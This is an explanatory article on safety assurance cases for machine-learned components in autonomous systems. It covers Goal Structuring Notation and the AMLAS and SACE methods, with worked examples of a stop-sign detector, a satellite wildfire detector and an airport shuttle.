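# Assurance Cases for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems

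## What is an assurance case, and what changes when a component is learned?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When that property is safety, the assurance case is a safety case, and its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The evidence may be test results, calculations, inspection records or trial logs. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence justifies the claim. Developers write the case, independent assessors and regulators challenge it, and someone has to keep it up to date while the system is in service.

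Cars, aircraft, drones and robots now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than hand-written rules. A typical example is a neural network that finds people or road signs in camera images. The usual methods for checking safety-critical software assume that somebody wrote down what the software should do and then wrote code to do it. Nobody wrote the rules a network uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, so a safety case that depends on the network needs other support.

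### Where safety cases came from

The practice developed in British high-hazard industry. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces it to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required every plant to obtain a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Offshore oil adopted the practice later, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988 led to the deaths of 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that regulation should require a safety case from the operator for each installation. Rail and civil aviation also adopted safety cases. In defence, the turning point was 1996, when the Ministry of Defence wrote them into its standard for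 buying equipment, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries.

Safety cases suit regulation that sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. Wilkinson contrasts two old factory rules. A 1965 regulation barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required owners to fence dangerous machinery securely, but let them choose how. A safety-case regime sets goals as the Factories Act did, and the operator argues that the plant meets them while the regulator challenges the argument. This approach is appealing for a new technology because nobody yet knows the right detailed rules.

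In Wilkinson's experience, much of the benefit comes from preparing the case. While preparing one for a 1970s platform, the operator discovered that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Sujan and colleagues also record the complaint that companies have sometimes treated the safety case as a tick-box exercise.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

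Most assurance cases for machine learning use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments as boxes and arrows. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its rules are in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour. The top goal, a claim in a rectangle, reads "The robot stops before it touches a person in its path". Next to it hang two pieces of context, which fix the scope of the claim: the pavements of one town in daylight, and a particular version of the robot. Below the goal comes a strategy, the reasoning that links it to smaller goals. Here the strategy is to argue over the steps of stopping, and it leads to three sub-goals:

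- The person detector reports anyone within 3 metres ahead, within 0.3 seconds.
- The controller commands a full stop, without noticeable delay, whenever the detector reports a person.
- The brakes halt the robot within 1 metre of the command.

At top speed the robot covers half a metre in 0.3 seconds and another metre while braking, so it needs 1.5 metres to stop. The argument therefore holds only if nobody steps into the path less than 1.5 metres ahead, an assumption that GSN puts in an oval. Circles at the bottom of the diagram, called solutions, refer to the evidence. Measured stops on wet and dry paving support the braking goal, and a code review and software tests support the controller goal. The solution for the detector, a neural network, is its score on 10,000 labelled photographs.

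The drawing means that if all three sub-goals are true, the top goal is also true, given the context and the assumption. No chain of arrows may loop back, because a goal would then support itself. The drawing lets a critic point to the exact box or arrow that looks wrong, but SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), serves much the same purpose and adds an explicit "side claim" to justify each step from sub-claims to claim.

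Many robots and cars need similar arguments, so engineers write argument patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a set of them as part of AMLAS, a method for arguing about one learned component. One goal in the set claims that "{ML component}" satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. For the robot, an engineer would fill that blank with "the person detector". Patterns save labour and spread good practice, though Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

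### Confidence and doubt

The three sub-goals don't address how far anyone should trust the photographs behind the detector's score. GSN handles this with an assurance claim point, a small black square on an arrow or a box that marks where a separate argument must show why that link or item deserves confidence. A square on the arrow from the test score to the detector goal would lead to an argument that the photographs resemble the town's pavements and that the labels are right. In SACE, a companion method for whole autonomous systems, many of the patterns are attached to such squares. For example, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, put one on the list of dangerous scenarios, because an argument that deals with every item on the list depends on the quality of the list.

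A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote CAE templates for autonomous systems for a British defence research agency, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as the log of a trial in which the robot ran into somebody on crutches. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it to be false. For example, if all 10,000 photographs were taken in summer, the score gives no reason to think that the detector recognises people in winter coats, although it may.

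The 2021 edition of GSN added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything a challenge has defeated. SCSC warns that people using these symbols often attack the evidence when the fault lies in the inference. The summer photographs are a good record of what the detector did in summer, but the inference from that record to a claim about the whole year fails. The developers can repair it by collecting winter photographs, or they can narrow the context to summer and accept a weaker claim. The doubt that remains after such repairs is hard to quantify. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculus of confidence a research topic and expect that in many situations assessors will judge whether a doubt still matters.

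### Hazards, safety requirements and the operating domain

Safety engineers start by listing hazards, which are system states or events that could lead to harm. For example, a robot rolling towards a person it has not detected is a hazard, and the injury it could cause is the harm. Engineers then derive safety requirements from the hazards. These are the conditions the system must meet to keep the risk acceptable, and engineers divide them among the components.

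Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. Missing one is hazardous because the car may enter a junction at speed. The first step is to decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance gives the tolerable chance of missing any single sign. The camera captures each sign in many successive frames, so the next step is to work out how many of those frames the detector must get right for the car to respond in time. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign. With illustrative figures, the resulting requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames captured within 80 metres of it.

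A companion requirement limits false positives, since a car that brakes for a sign that is not there risks being hit from behind. The probability of a false positive must be below 1% in each frame. At thirty frames a second, a detector right at that limit would report a phantom stop sign about once every three seconds, so the limit makes sense only if the downstream software waits for consistent detections across several frames.

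All of these numbers apply only to certain roads, weather and speeds. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work; SACE's corresponding term is the operational domain model. The delivery robot's ODD was the pavements of one town in daylight. A safety claim covers only the conditions it names, so Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument for what happens when the system is outside them. Describing the domain completely is hard on open roads, and Paterson and colleagues treat how to show that a description is complete as an unsolved research problem.

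### What learning changes

Conventional software assurance starts from written requirements. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers refine the requirements, trace them to the code and test the code against them. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Code that no test has run suggests a missing test or a function that no requirement calls for. This process suits the robot's controller well, but not its person detector.

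Developers cannot write a detailed specification for detecting a person in video, because a single high-definition frame is a list of over six million numbers and nobody can write down which lists contain a person. Instead, they collect examples, label them, and use a training algorithm to adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. The data take the place of the specification. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that a data set is at best an incomplete description of the problem. If the data contain no wheelchair users, the specification has a gap that a reviewer will not find by reading a requirements document.

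Reading the code does not help much either. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and people cannot interpret them. A reviewer could confirm that the program multiplies and adds them correctly and still not know whether the robot will notice a man behind an umbrella. Test coverage loses its meaning as well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case is enough to reach 100%, because every neuron takes some part in processing every input.

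Learned behaviour is also statistical. A network's mistakes are scattered among the possible inputs, and nobody can list them beforehand, so developers can usually claim at most an error rate. A network with fixed weights still normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image.

Failures are also harder to fix in a learned component. If the controller does not brake because a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "less than", an engineer can find the line, correct it and explain why the fault is gone. If the detector misses a man carrying a ladder, there is no single faulty weight to correct. Engineers usually add pictures of people with ladders to the training data and retrain the detector, which changes many weights at once and may alter its output on images without ladders.

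In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers existing development assurance unsuited to learning processes. It proposes extending it with "learning assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the component will handle inputs that were not in its training data. Aviation grades components from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. EASA will not at first accept networks that learn from labelled examples at levels A or B.

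Conventional assurance already extends to some learned components at lower levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function for which the US regulator agreed a means of compliance within its existing certification framework. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) puts the present limit at level C, which some applications, such as a classifier for runway signs, have reached, because standard verification is not enough above that level.

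### Three sets of data

Because reading the code reveals so little, the argument relies heavily on data, and it matters who has seen which data. Developers train and tune the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. They don't see the verification data until the model is finished, and those data are used only for the independent check. This separation is needed because a model can do well on examples it has in effect memorised, and a team that keeps looking at the same test scores will end up tuning the model to them. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be deliberately difficult, with more fog, low light and half-hidden signs than would occur naturally.

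### Accurate, reliable, safe

That choice has a consequence for how to read the results. A model's accuracy is the share of right answers on some particular data set. Its reliability concerns how often it fails in use, and this depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs there. Zhao and colleagues measure reliability as the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is, say, one camera image:

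probability of failure = sum, over all inputs x, of [1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × (probability that x occurs in use)

Suppose the robot's detector fails on 0.5% of daytime images and 10% of night images. On a test set in which 2% of the images were taken at night, it fails 0.69% of the time, so its makers can truthfully report an accuracy above 99%. If the town later uses the robot for a shift in which 30% of the images are taken at night, the failure rate rises to 3.35%, nearly five times as high, even though the model is the same.

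A safety claim covers the whole robot and the street where it operates. The robot may be dangerous if its brakes are weak, even with an excellent detector, and it may be safe with a poor one if it crawls and a bumper switch cuts the motor at the lightest touch. Detection errors also differ in their consequences, but the sum above gives equal weight to reporting a pedestrian as a cyclist, for whom the robot would still stop, and reporting a pedestrian as empty pavement. To get from a failure rate to a safety claim, somebody has to work out which failures lead to a hazard and what the rest of the system does when they occur.

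## How does AMLAS build the argument for one learned component?

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component while its developers build the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York first set it out in a 2021 manual, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues applied all six stages to their stop-sign detector in a 2025 journal paper.

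At each stage the team produces certain documents and then fills in an argument pattern that refers to them. Each document has a letter code that appears on the boxes in the patterns, so a reviewer can trace a claim to its evidence.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
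| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | "ML safety requirements", which engineers can test a model against; results of checking them | The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; development, internal test and verification data; a log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
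| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The chosen model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; the model; verification data | Results of tests and proofs; a justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; specification of the target platform | A log of assumptions; a check of the platform; integration test results | The component satisfies its allocated requirements once it is in the system |

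### How the patterns join

The claim from stage 1 is at the top of the argument, which splits below it into development and deployment branches. The development branch starts with the stage 2 pattern, which contains two claims. The first is that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the second is that the model meets them. The second claim breaks down into one claim for each requirement, and each becomes the top of its own copy of the stage 5 pattern, where test results or proofs support it. The deployment branch is the stage 6 pattern.

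AMLAS attaches the argument patterns for data and learning outside this main line, at assurance claim points on the boxes that name the data and the model. Good data and careful training therefore give reasons to trust the tests that show the detector meets a requirement, but they cannot show this themselves.

When a test fails at stage 5, the fix is usually in an earlier stage. If the detector misses signs in fog, the training set may have too few foggy images, the network may be a poor choice, or the requirement may cover more fog than the car will ever meet. In the 2021 manual, Hawkins and colleagues therefore have the team revisit the data, the learning or the requirements. Any change reopens the claims that depend on it, since new images produce a new model, which must be tested again.

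Going back creates a risk that the team will weaken a requirement, since that is the easiest way to pass a test. Only the claim about valid translation rules this out, so the team has to argue that claim again. The verification data, including the images that the model failed on, must also stay hidden from the developers.

### Scoping: three requirements for a stop sign

Requirements at stage 1 do not mention machine learning and would apply equally to a hand-written detector. They do depend on the rest of the car, because a backup sensor or a supervising human may reduce what the detector has to achieve. Paterson and colleagues allocate three requirements to it, and the first two are the limits on missed and phantom signs from the previous section:

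- **SR1:** it detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the probability of a phantom stop sign is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A sign's position matters because some signs apply only to some vehicles. If a car on a motorway mistakes an exit road's stop sign for one on the main carriageway, it may brake hard in fast traffic.

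The pattern includes the assumption that the system safety process has identified these requirements correctly. A reviewer should question that assumption first, because the later stages depend on it. SR1, for example, is unclear about whether its 95% figure applies to each sign or to the frames from all signs pooled together. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at thirty frames a second, and scattered misses in 5% of them would do no harm. But successive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a faded sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still score 95%. The words "any stop sign" suggest that the figure should hold for each sign separately, and this should be explicit in the requirement.

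### Requirements: can one score stand for three?

Stage 2 must produce at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs somewhat different from its training data. For performance, Paterson and colleagues replace SR1, SR2 and SR3 with the single condition that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90.

A detector draws a box around each object it reports and gives the box a label and a confidence score. Testers decide whether a box is right by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. In use, engineers choose a confidence threshold and the car ignores every box below it. Average precision covers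 all the thresholds at once. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula, in which P and R are the precision and recall at the nth threshold, starting from the strictest:

average precision = sum, over all thresholds n, of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all object classes. The stop sign is the only class here, so the two are the same.

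A detector can score 0.90 and still break any of the three requirements, even though the score depends on missed signs, false reports and the placing of boxes. In the simplest case, SR1 requires the detector to find 95% of the signs, but a detector that finds 90% and never reports a false one scores exactly 0.90.

For SR2, suppose a test set has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each and 1,000 frames with none. The detector finds 960 of the signs, always with a confidence above 0.6, and reports phantom signs in 200 of the empty frames, with confidences between 0.3 and 0.5. Its average precision is 0.96, because the phantoms rank below all the correct boxes, so they don't affect the sum. A confidence threshold of 0.55 removes all the phantoms. Lowering it to 0.3 lets them through in 20% of empty frames, twenty times the limit, but the average precision is still 0.96. *Hardware faults that matter*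 (2022) reports the same effect in simulated detections, where extra false boxes with low confidence hardly change the score, even when they are numerous and potentially dangerous.

SR3 concerns distance in metres, while IoU compares areas in an image. If a sign is 80 metres away and the box around it is well centred but 10% too small in width and height, the IoU is 0.81, which would pass a common threshold such as 0.5. But if the car judges distance from the apparent size of the sign, it will place the sign almost 9 metres too far away.

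Paterson and colleagues recognise that the figure of 0.90 needs justifying, and they propose to show that an IoU that violates the precision requirement also violates SR3. This would establish that every detector that meets SR3 passes the test, but the safety case requires evidence of the converse, that every detector that passes the test meets SR3.

Average precision alone is therefore not enough. Paterson and colleagues write that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and the 2021 manual warns that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. A sounder translation would keep three limits, all measured at the threshold the car will use: the share of frames in which the model finds each nearby sign, the share in which it reports a sign that isn't there, and the position error in metres. Average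 precision would remain useful for comparing candidate models before anyone has chosen a threshold.

Stage 2 also includes a check that could expose the fault. Experts review the ML safety requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them. If the engineers simulated several detectors that all score 0.90 but make different mistakes, some of the simulated cars would probably run stop signs.

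Under the robustness requirement, the component must reach the same score across a table of conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare is absent or comes from an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees, and the ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign may be fully visible, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and its damage may be absent, minor or severe. That makes 1,728 combinations, though not all can occur. If testers average the score over all combinations, complete failure in a handful will barely lower it, so the requirement should state which conditions must pass separately.

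### Data, learning and verification

In Stage 3, the team argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes images of signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain. Relevance is still the first property to question, because the remaining images show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right and most signs are therefore on the opposite side of the picture from where they would be in Britain.

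At stage 4 the team chooses YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and starts from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles see similar scenes. Because training involves chance, each run yields a different model. The team tests many candidates on the internal test data and keeps those that meet SR1 and SR2. Among these it looks for a model that no other candidate beats on missed signs without reporting more false ones. This means measuring the two errors separately, which the stage 2 requirement did not include. A reviewer should be wary of the chosen model's test score, because part of its lead over the other candidates comes from luck on those particular images.

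Stage 5 therefore uses the verification data, which include deliberately difficult images, and testers who are independent of the developers. For the stop-sign detector, the images cover the extremes of the table, and the testers also add artificial fog until the model fails. In an illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 when the fog setting passes 0.5. The DeepCert tool can add proofs for individual images. The argument is weakest in connecting these tests to the road, because a fog setting of 0.5 is a degree of image distortion and supports the safety claim only if somebody shows that fog on the car's routes stays below it. The 2021 manual calls for arguments that the test platform and any mathematical model of the network represent the real thing, but it does not develop either argument.

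### Deployment: checking the compressed model

The car's computer in the example needs TensorFlow Lite, a lightweight version of the software library the developers used. Converting the network to this format stores its weights with less precision, which can make the detector worse. Stage 5 verified the model on the development machine, so the team repeats the verification on the car's own hardware to confirm that the converted model still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

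The first doubt at this stage is that repeating the stage 5 tests may not measure the right things. Those tests checked average precision, so repeating them would show whether compression had lowered that score but would not test the three original requirements. The stage 6 pattern also calls for monitoring after release, in case the assumptions in the deployment log no longer hold.

### A full application: wildfire alerts from orbit

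*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a real design. Two of the people behind AMLAS wrote it with two engineers from Craft Prospect, a Glasgow space company. In the design, eight small satellites would photograph Oregon. An onboard neural network would mark the burning areas, and the satellite would send a short text alert to the ground instead of a 20-megabyte image. The team identified two hazards: emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist.

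The system had to locate fires to within 200 metres, raise the alarm within three hours, identify 95% of the active fires it photographed, and give no more false alarms than NASA's existing alert service. Meeting the three-hour limit depends mostly on orbits and communications, so the team left it out of the network's requirements. The others became separate limits for the network, so that a good result on one could not offset a bad result on another. The area it marked could not extend 6 pixels (180 metres) or more beyond the real fire, it had to detect 95% of fires above a set intensity, and it could give at most 52 false alarms a month. The network had to meet these limits across several land types, cloud levels and seasons.

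However, the figure of 52 is questionable because it is the NASA service's average monthly number of false alarms for the whole United States, out of about 5,000 detections, and Oregon covers less than 3% of the country. A system within the limit could produce as many false alarms in Oregon alone as the NASA service now produces nationwide.

Most of the development images came from South America and were labelled automatically, and the team expected some intense urban heat to be wrongly labelled as fire. An early network missed large areas of burning land, so the developers cut the images into smaller tiles and trained again. On 1,000 internal test tiles, the new network missed fire in 8 and gave no false alarms. The team interpreted this as detecting 99.2% of fires, but that figure is the share of all tiles classified correctly, not the share of fires detected, which the requirement concerns.

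People from another organisation then collected verification images from places such as New Zealand's forests, North Dakota's farmland and Tokyo. The model failed on every urban image, producing many false detections, plausibly because of the faulty urban labels. It failed on another image because the marked area did not line up with the fire, and the team could not explain why. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model does not suit urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use. The independent check found a serious weakness that the internal tests had missed. However, the table of conditions still included urban land, so the model fails the robustness requirement until somebody improves it or narrows the table.

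For deployment, the team fed recorded satellite images of Oregon to the component in a hardware simulation. NASA's fire records turned out to be unusable for checking the results, because the two sets of images came from different times. The team judged the 921 detections by eye instead, with three ways of treating doubtful pixels:

| Reading | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
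| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Strict | 7 | 96 |

Hawkins and colleagues write that the strict reading "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but its figure of 96 is nearly double that. They also describe the detections as coming from a satellite pass, whereas the limit is for a month. If a single pass produced them, a second like it in the same month would exceed the limit even on the moderate reading. The component had not yet flown on a satellite when the paper appeared, so there were no operational data to settle the matter. In the method's favour, readers can find these problems because the paper sets out the limits, the reasons for them and the results.

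### Use in other sectors, and limits

AMLAS has also been used in medicine, road transport and defence. Paterson and colleagues describe its use on the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Scoping and requirements were the hard part, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. Clinical use of a prostate cancer system revealed a hazard that the designers had not listed, in which the software correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. This led the team to reconsider its hazard analysis. An outside group applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. A talk by a Thales engineer, listed as UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), covered aligning the assurance of naval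 camera systems with AMLAS.

The method has also informed guidance for British defence and the National Health Service, and an international standard for AI in road vehicles. This uptake is weaker evidence for the method than a record of safer systems would be, and Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability". In 2025 they were still running case studies to assess how practical the method is and how clear the resulting safety cases are.

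Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, argue in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that AMLAS evidence takes a lot of work to produce, the process is largely manual and few tools support it. York does offer a prototype tool, a Microsoft Visio add-on from May 2022 that assembles the safety case as the team works through the stages, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

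AMLAS is designed mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. The AI Clinician falls outside that description because it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outcomes instead of labelled answers. AMLAS-RL adapts the method for such systems. Generative models are also outside the method's main scope, which matters for newer driving systems that combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. The paper argues that existing approaches do not address hazards of this kind, and it proposes new patterns for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones.

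Even for a stop-sign detector, the argument depends on requirements that AMLAS takes as given. If the car needs 100 metres to stop on a wet road, a detector that meets SR1 may still detect the sign too late. Only a safety case for the whole car can establish that 80 metres is enough.

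## How is the argument for the whole autonomous system made?

Teams use SACE, the companion method to AMLAS, to build the safety case for a complete autonomous system, such as a driverless shuttle or an underwater vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues describe version 1.1, issued in July 2026; the first version dates from July 2022. SACE assumes that the team already has an ordinary safety process for brakes, wiring and other conventional parts, and it adds the work that autonomy requires. It has eight stages, and the team returns to earlier stages whenever a later one reveals a problem.

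| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describes the domain, the tasks the system performs on its own and the scenarios it will meet |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Finds situations in which a decision by the system could lead to harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specifies how the whole system must behave to keep those risks acceptable |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides that behaviour into requirements for subsystems and components |
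| 5. Design | Justifies the design decisions at each level |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design itself has introduced |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | Shows that the system stays safe when it leaves its domain |
| 8. Verification | Gathers evidence that the system meets its requirements |

### Safe inside the domain and safe outside it

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. The argument pattern splits this into one claim that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and another that it remains so outside that context. Together these cover all conditions if the context has a sharp boundary, but often it doesn't. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and cannot tell when sleet has turned to snow.

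The team argues that it has dealt with every hazardous scenario inside the context because the system satisfies its safe operating concept. Separate arguments must justify confidence in the description of the context, the list of scenarios and the concept. For operation outside the context, the team argues that the system recognises when it is leaving, stays safe as it crosses the boundary and then follows a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable.

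Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers between an airport terminal and its car parks at up to 36 kilometres an hour. It reacts to a person ahead within half a second and brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, because some passengers stand. At top speed it needs 25 metres to stop, 5 while reacting and 20 while braking. Early trials suggest that in fog its detector picks up people only out to about half the visibility distance, so the team excludes fog with visibility below 50 metres from the shuttle's operating conditions. All these figures are illustrative.

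### How complete is the domain description?

In an operational domain model, the level of detail matters as much as the number of things listed. SACE gives two examples. A model for an office robot that lists "doors" is too coarse, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. A model for a shuttle in a pedestrian area should list children separately from adults.

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose starting with a rough model of the operating environment and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows the need, because recording the size, colour and texture of every possible object would be an endless task. They tried this on a robot that delivers packages in a university building. The first model listed little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Safety analysis then identified three objects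 that might be hard to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of lighting, so the team wrote a requirement for the minimum set of sensors that must be working in the dark.

This approach keeps the model manageable, but it can only lead a team to add detail about things that somebody already suspects. A team that did not know laser light passes through glass would have no reason to ask what the doors are made of. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the approach on only one robot, so it is too early to say how often it misses something.

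The same limit affects the list of operating scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, and they want people with varied experience to review the list and compare it with data from systems in use. Yet their stage 1 pattern includes the claim that the team has identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly". No team could support that claim for an open road. A team could more easily defend a claim that the search was thorough and that recent trials had revealed few new scenarios.

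### Hazards from the system's own decisions

A person asked to drive from York to London decides many details that nobody specified. According to *The Safety of Autonomy*, the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems is that these decisions pass to a machine, which lacks a human's understanding of context.

In stage 2, the team breaks each scenario into steps and marks the points where the system must make a choice. For each choice it lists the options and compares the real situation with what the system has detected. Here is part of the analysis for the shuttle as it approaches a pedestrian crossing:

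| Person on the crossing? | Shuttle detects a person? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Person safe; a following vehicle may hit the shuttle |
| Yes | Yes | Keep speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Keep speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | A following vehicle may hit the shuttle |
| No | No | Keep speed | Safe |

The two collisions have different causes, and a better detector would prevent only the one that follows a missed detection. Hawkins and colleagues therefore leave detection out of the definition of a hazardous scenario. Here, the scenario is that the shuttle keeps its speed as it approaches the crossing while a person is crossing. Their insulin pump example, in which the pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but doesn't change the infusion rate, shows why this is useful.

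The analysis is reliable only if the outcomes in its table are correct. SACE's table for a robot that meets an obstacle lists changing path as safe, but this is true only if the new path is clear. Fog also changes the outcomes for the shuttle, because an unnecessary stop is more dangerous when the driver behind cannot see the shuttle.

### From safe behaviour to a requirement on the detector

The safe operating concept describes behaviour an observer could see from outside the machine. One requirement for the shuttle would be that whenever a person is on the crossing, the shuttle stops before reaching it. The requirement does not mention cameras or brakes, because the team has not yet decided what each component must do.

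The concept can also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular conditions. In SACE's example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue only at low speed, to take its passengers somewhere safe. Osborne and Hawkins apply the idea to changes in the surroundings as well as to faults. The airport shuttle could slow to 18 kilometres an hour when visibility falls below 100 metres. At that speed it stops in 7.5 metres, so it could still stop in time if thickening fog quickly cut visibility to 15 metres.

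In Stage 4, the team then works down through the design in tiers. The first tier is the whole shuttle, the next might contain sensing, control and braking, and lower ones contain individual components. At each tier, the team must show that the new requirements preserve the intent of those above. The stopping requirement might be split into three requirements: the detector reports a person at least 25 metres ahead within 0.3 seconds, the controller commands braking within another 0.2 seconds, and the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration on a wet road.

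If the detector is a neural network, its requirement becomes an input to the first stage of AMLAS. The team separately calculates how often the detector may miss a person. When York launched SACE, Hawkins explained in University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) that the safety case from AMLAS then fits into the one for the whole system. If the AMLAS tests showed that the shuttle's detector was reliable only to 17 metres in the thickest permitted fog, the team could cut the top speed to 29 kilometres an hour, add another sensor or restrict operation to thinner fog. Each choice would require the team to revisit a different part of the argument.

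The guidance is unclear about where SACE ends. Its overview leaves requirements for individual components to other documents, but AMLAS starts from requirements that somebody has already allocated to the component. The worked example in stage 4 continues down to a detection component. A team would be wise to do the same, because otherwise nobody is responsible for the 25-metre figure.

Imrie and Stefanakos (2025), in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, describe a York project in which a robotic arm sorts objects inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for radioactive material. The team first analysed failures of the whole system and derived top-level requirements, such as keeping the glovebox intact, then applied AMLAS to the learned controller. The team assumed that objects are disentangled before the arm handles them, so the safety case for the whole glovebox would have to show that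 this happens.

A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers, so in stage 6 the team goes through the design with prompts such as "less" (the detector reports fewer people than are there) and "erroneous but credible" (it reports something false that looks plausible). In one of SACE's examples, a shuttle drives too close to the footpath because its cameras work badly in low, bright sun.

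### What version 1.1 changed in verification

At each tier, the pattern lets the team support a requirement by giving direct evidence, by breaking it down further, or both. If the team breaks down the stopping requirement, it also needs to test the whole shuttle, because good results for the detector and the brakes would not reveal a delay in the link between them.

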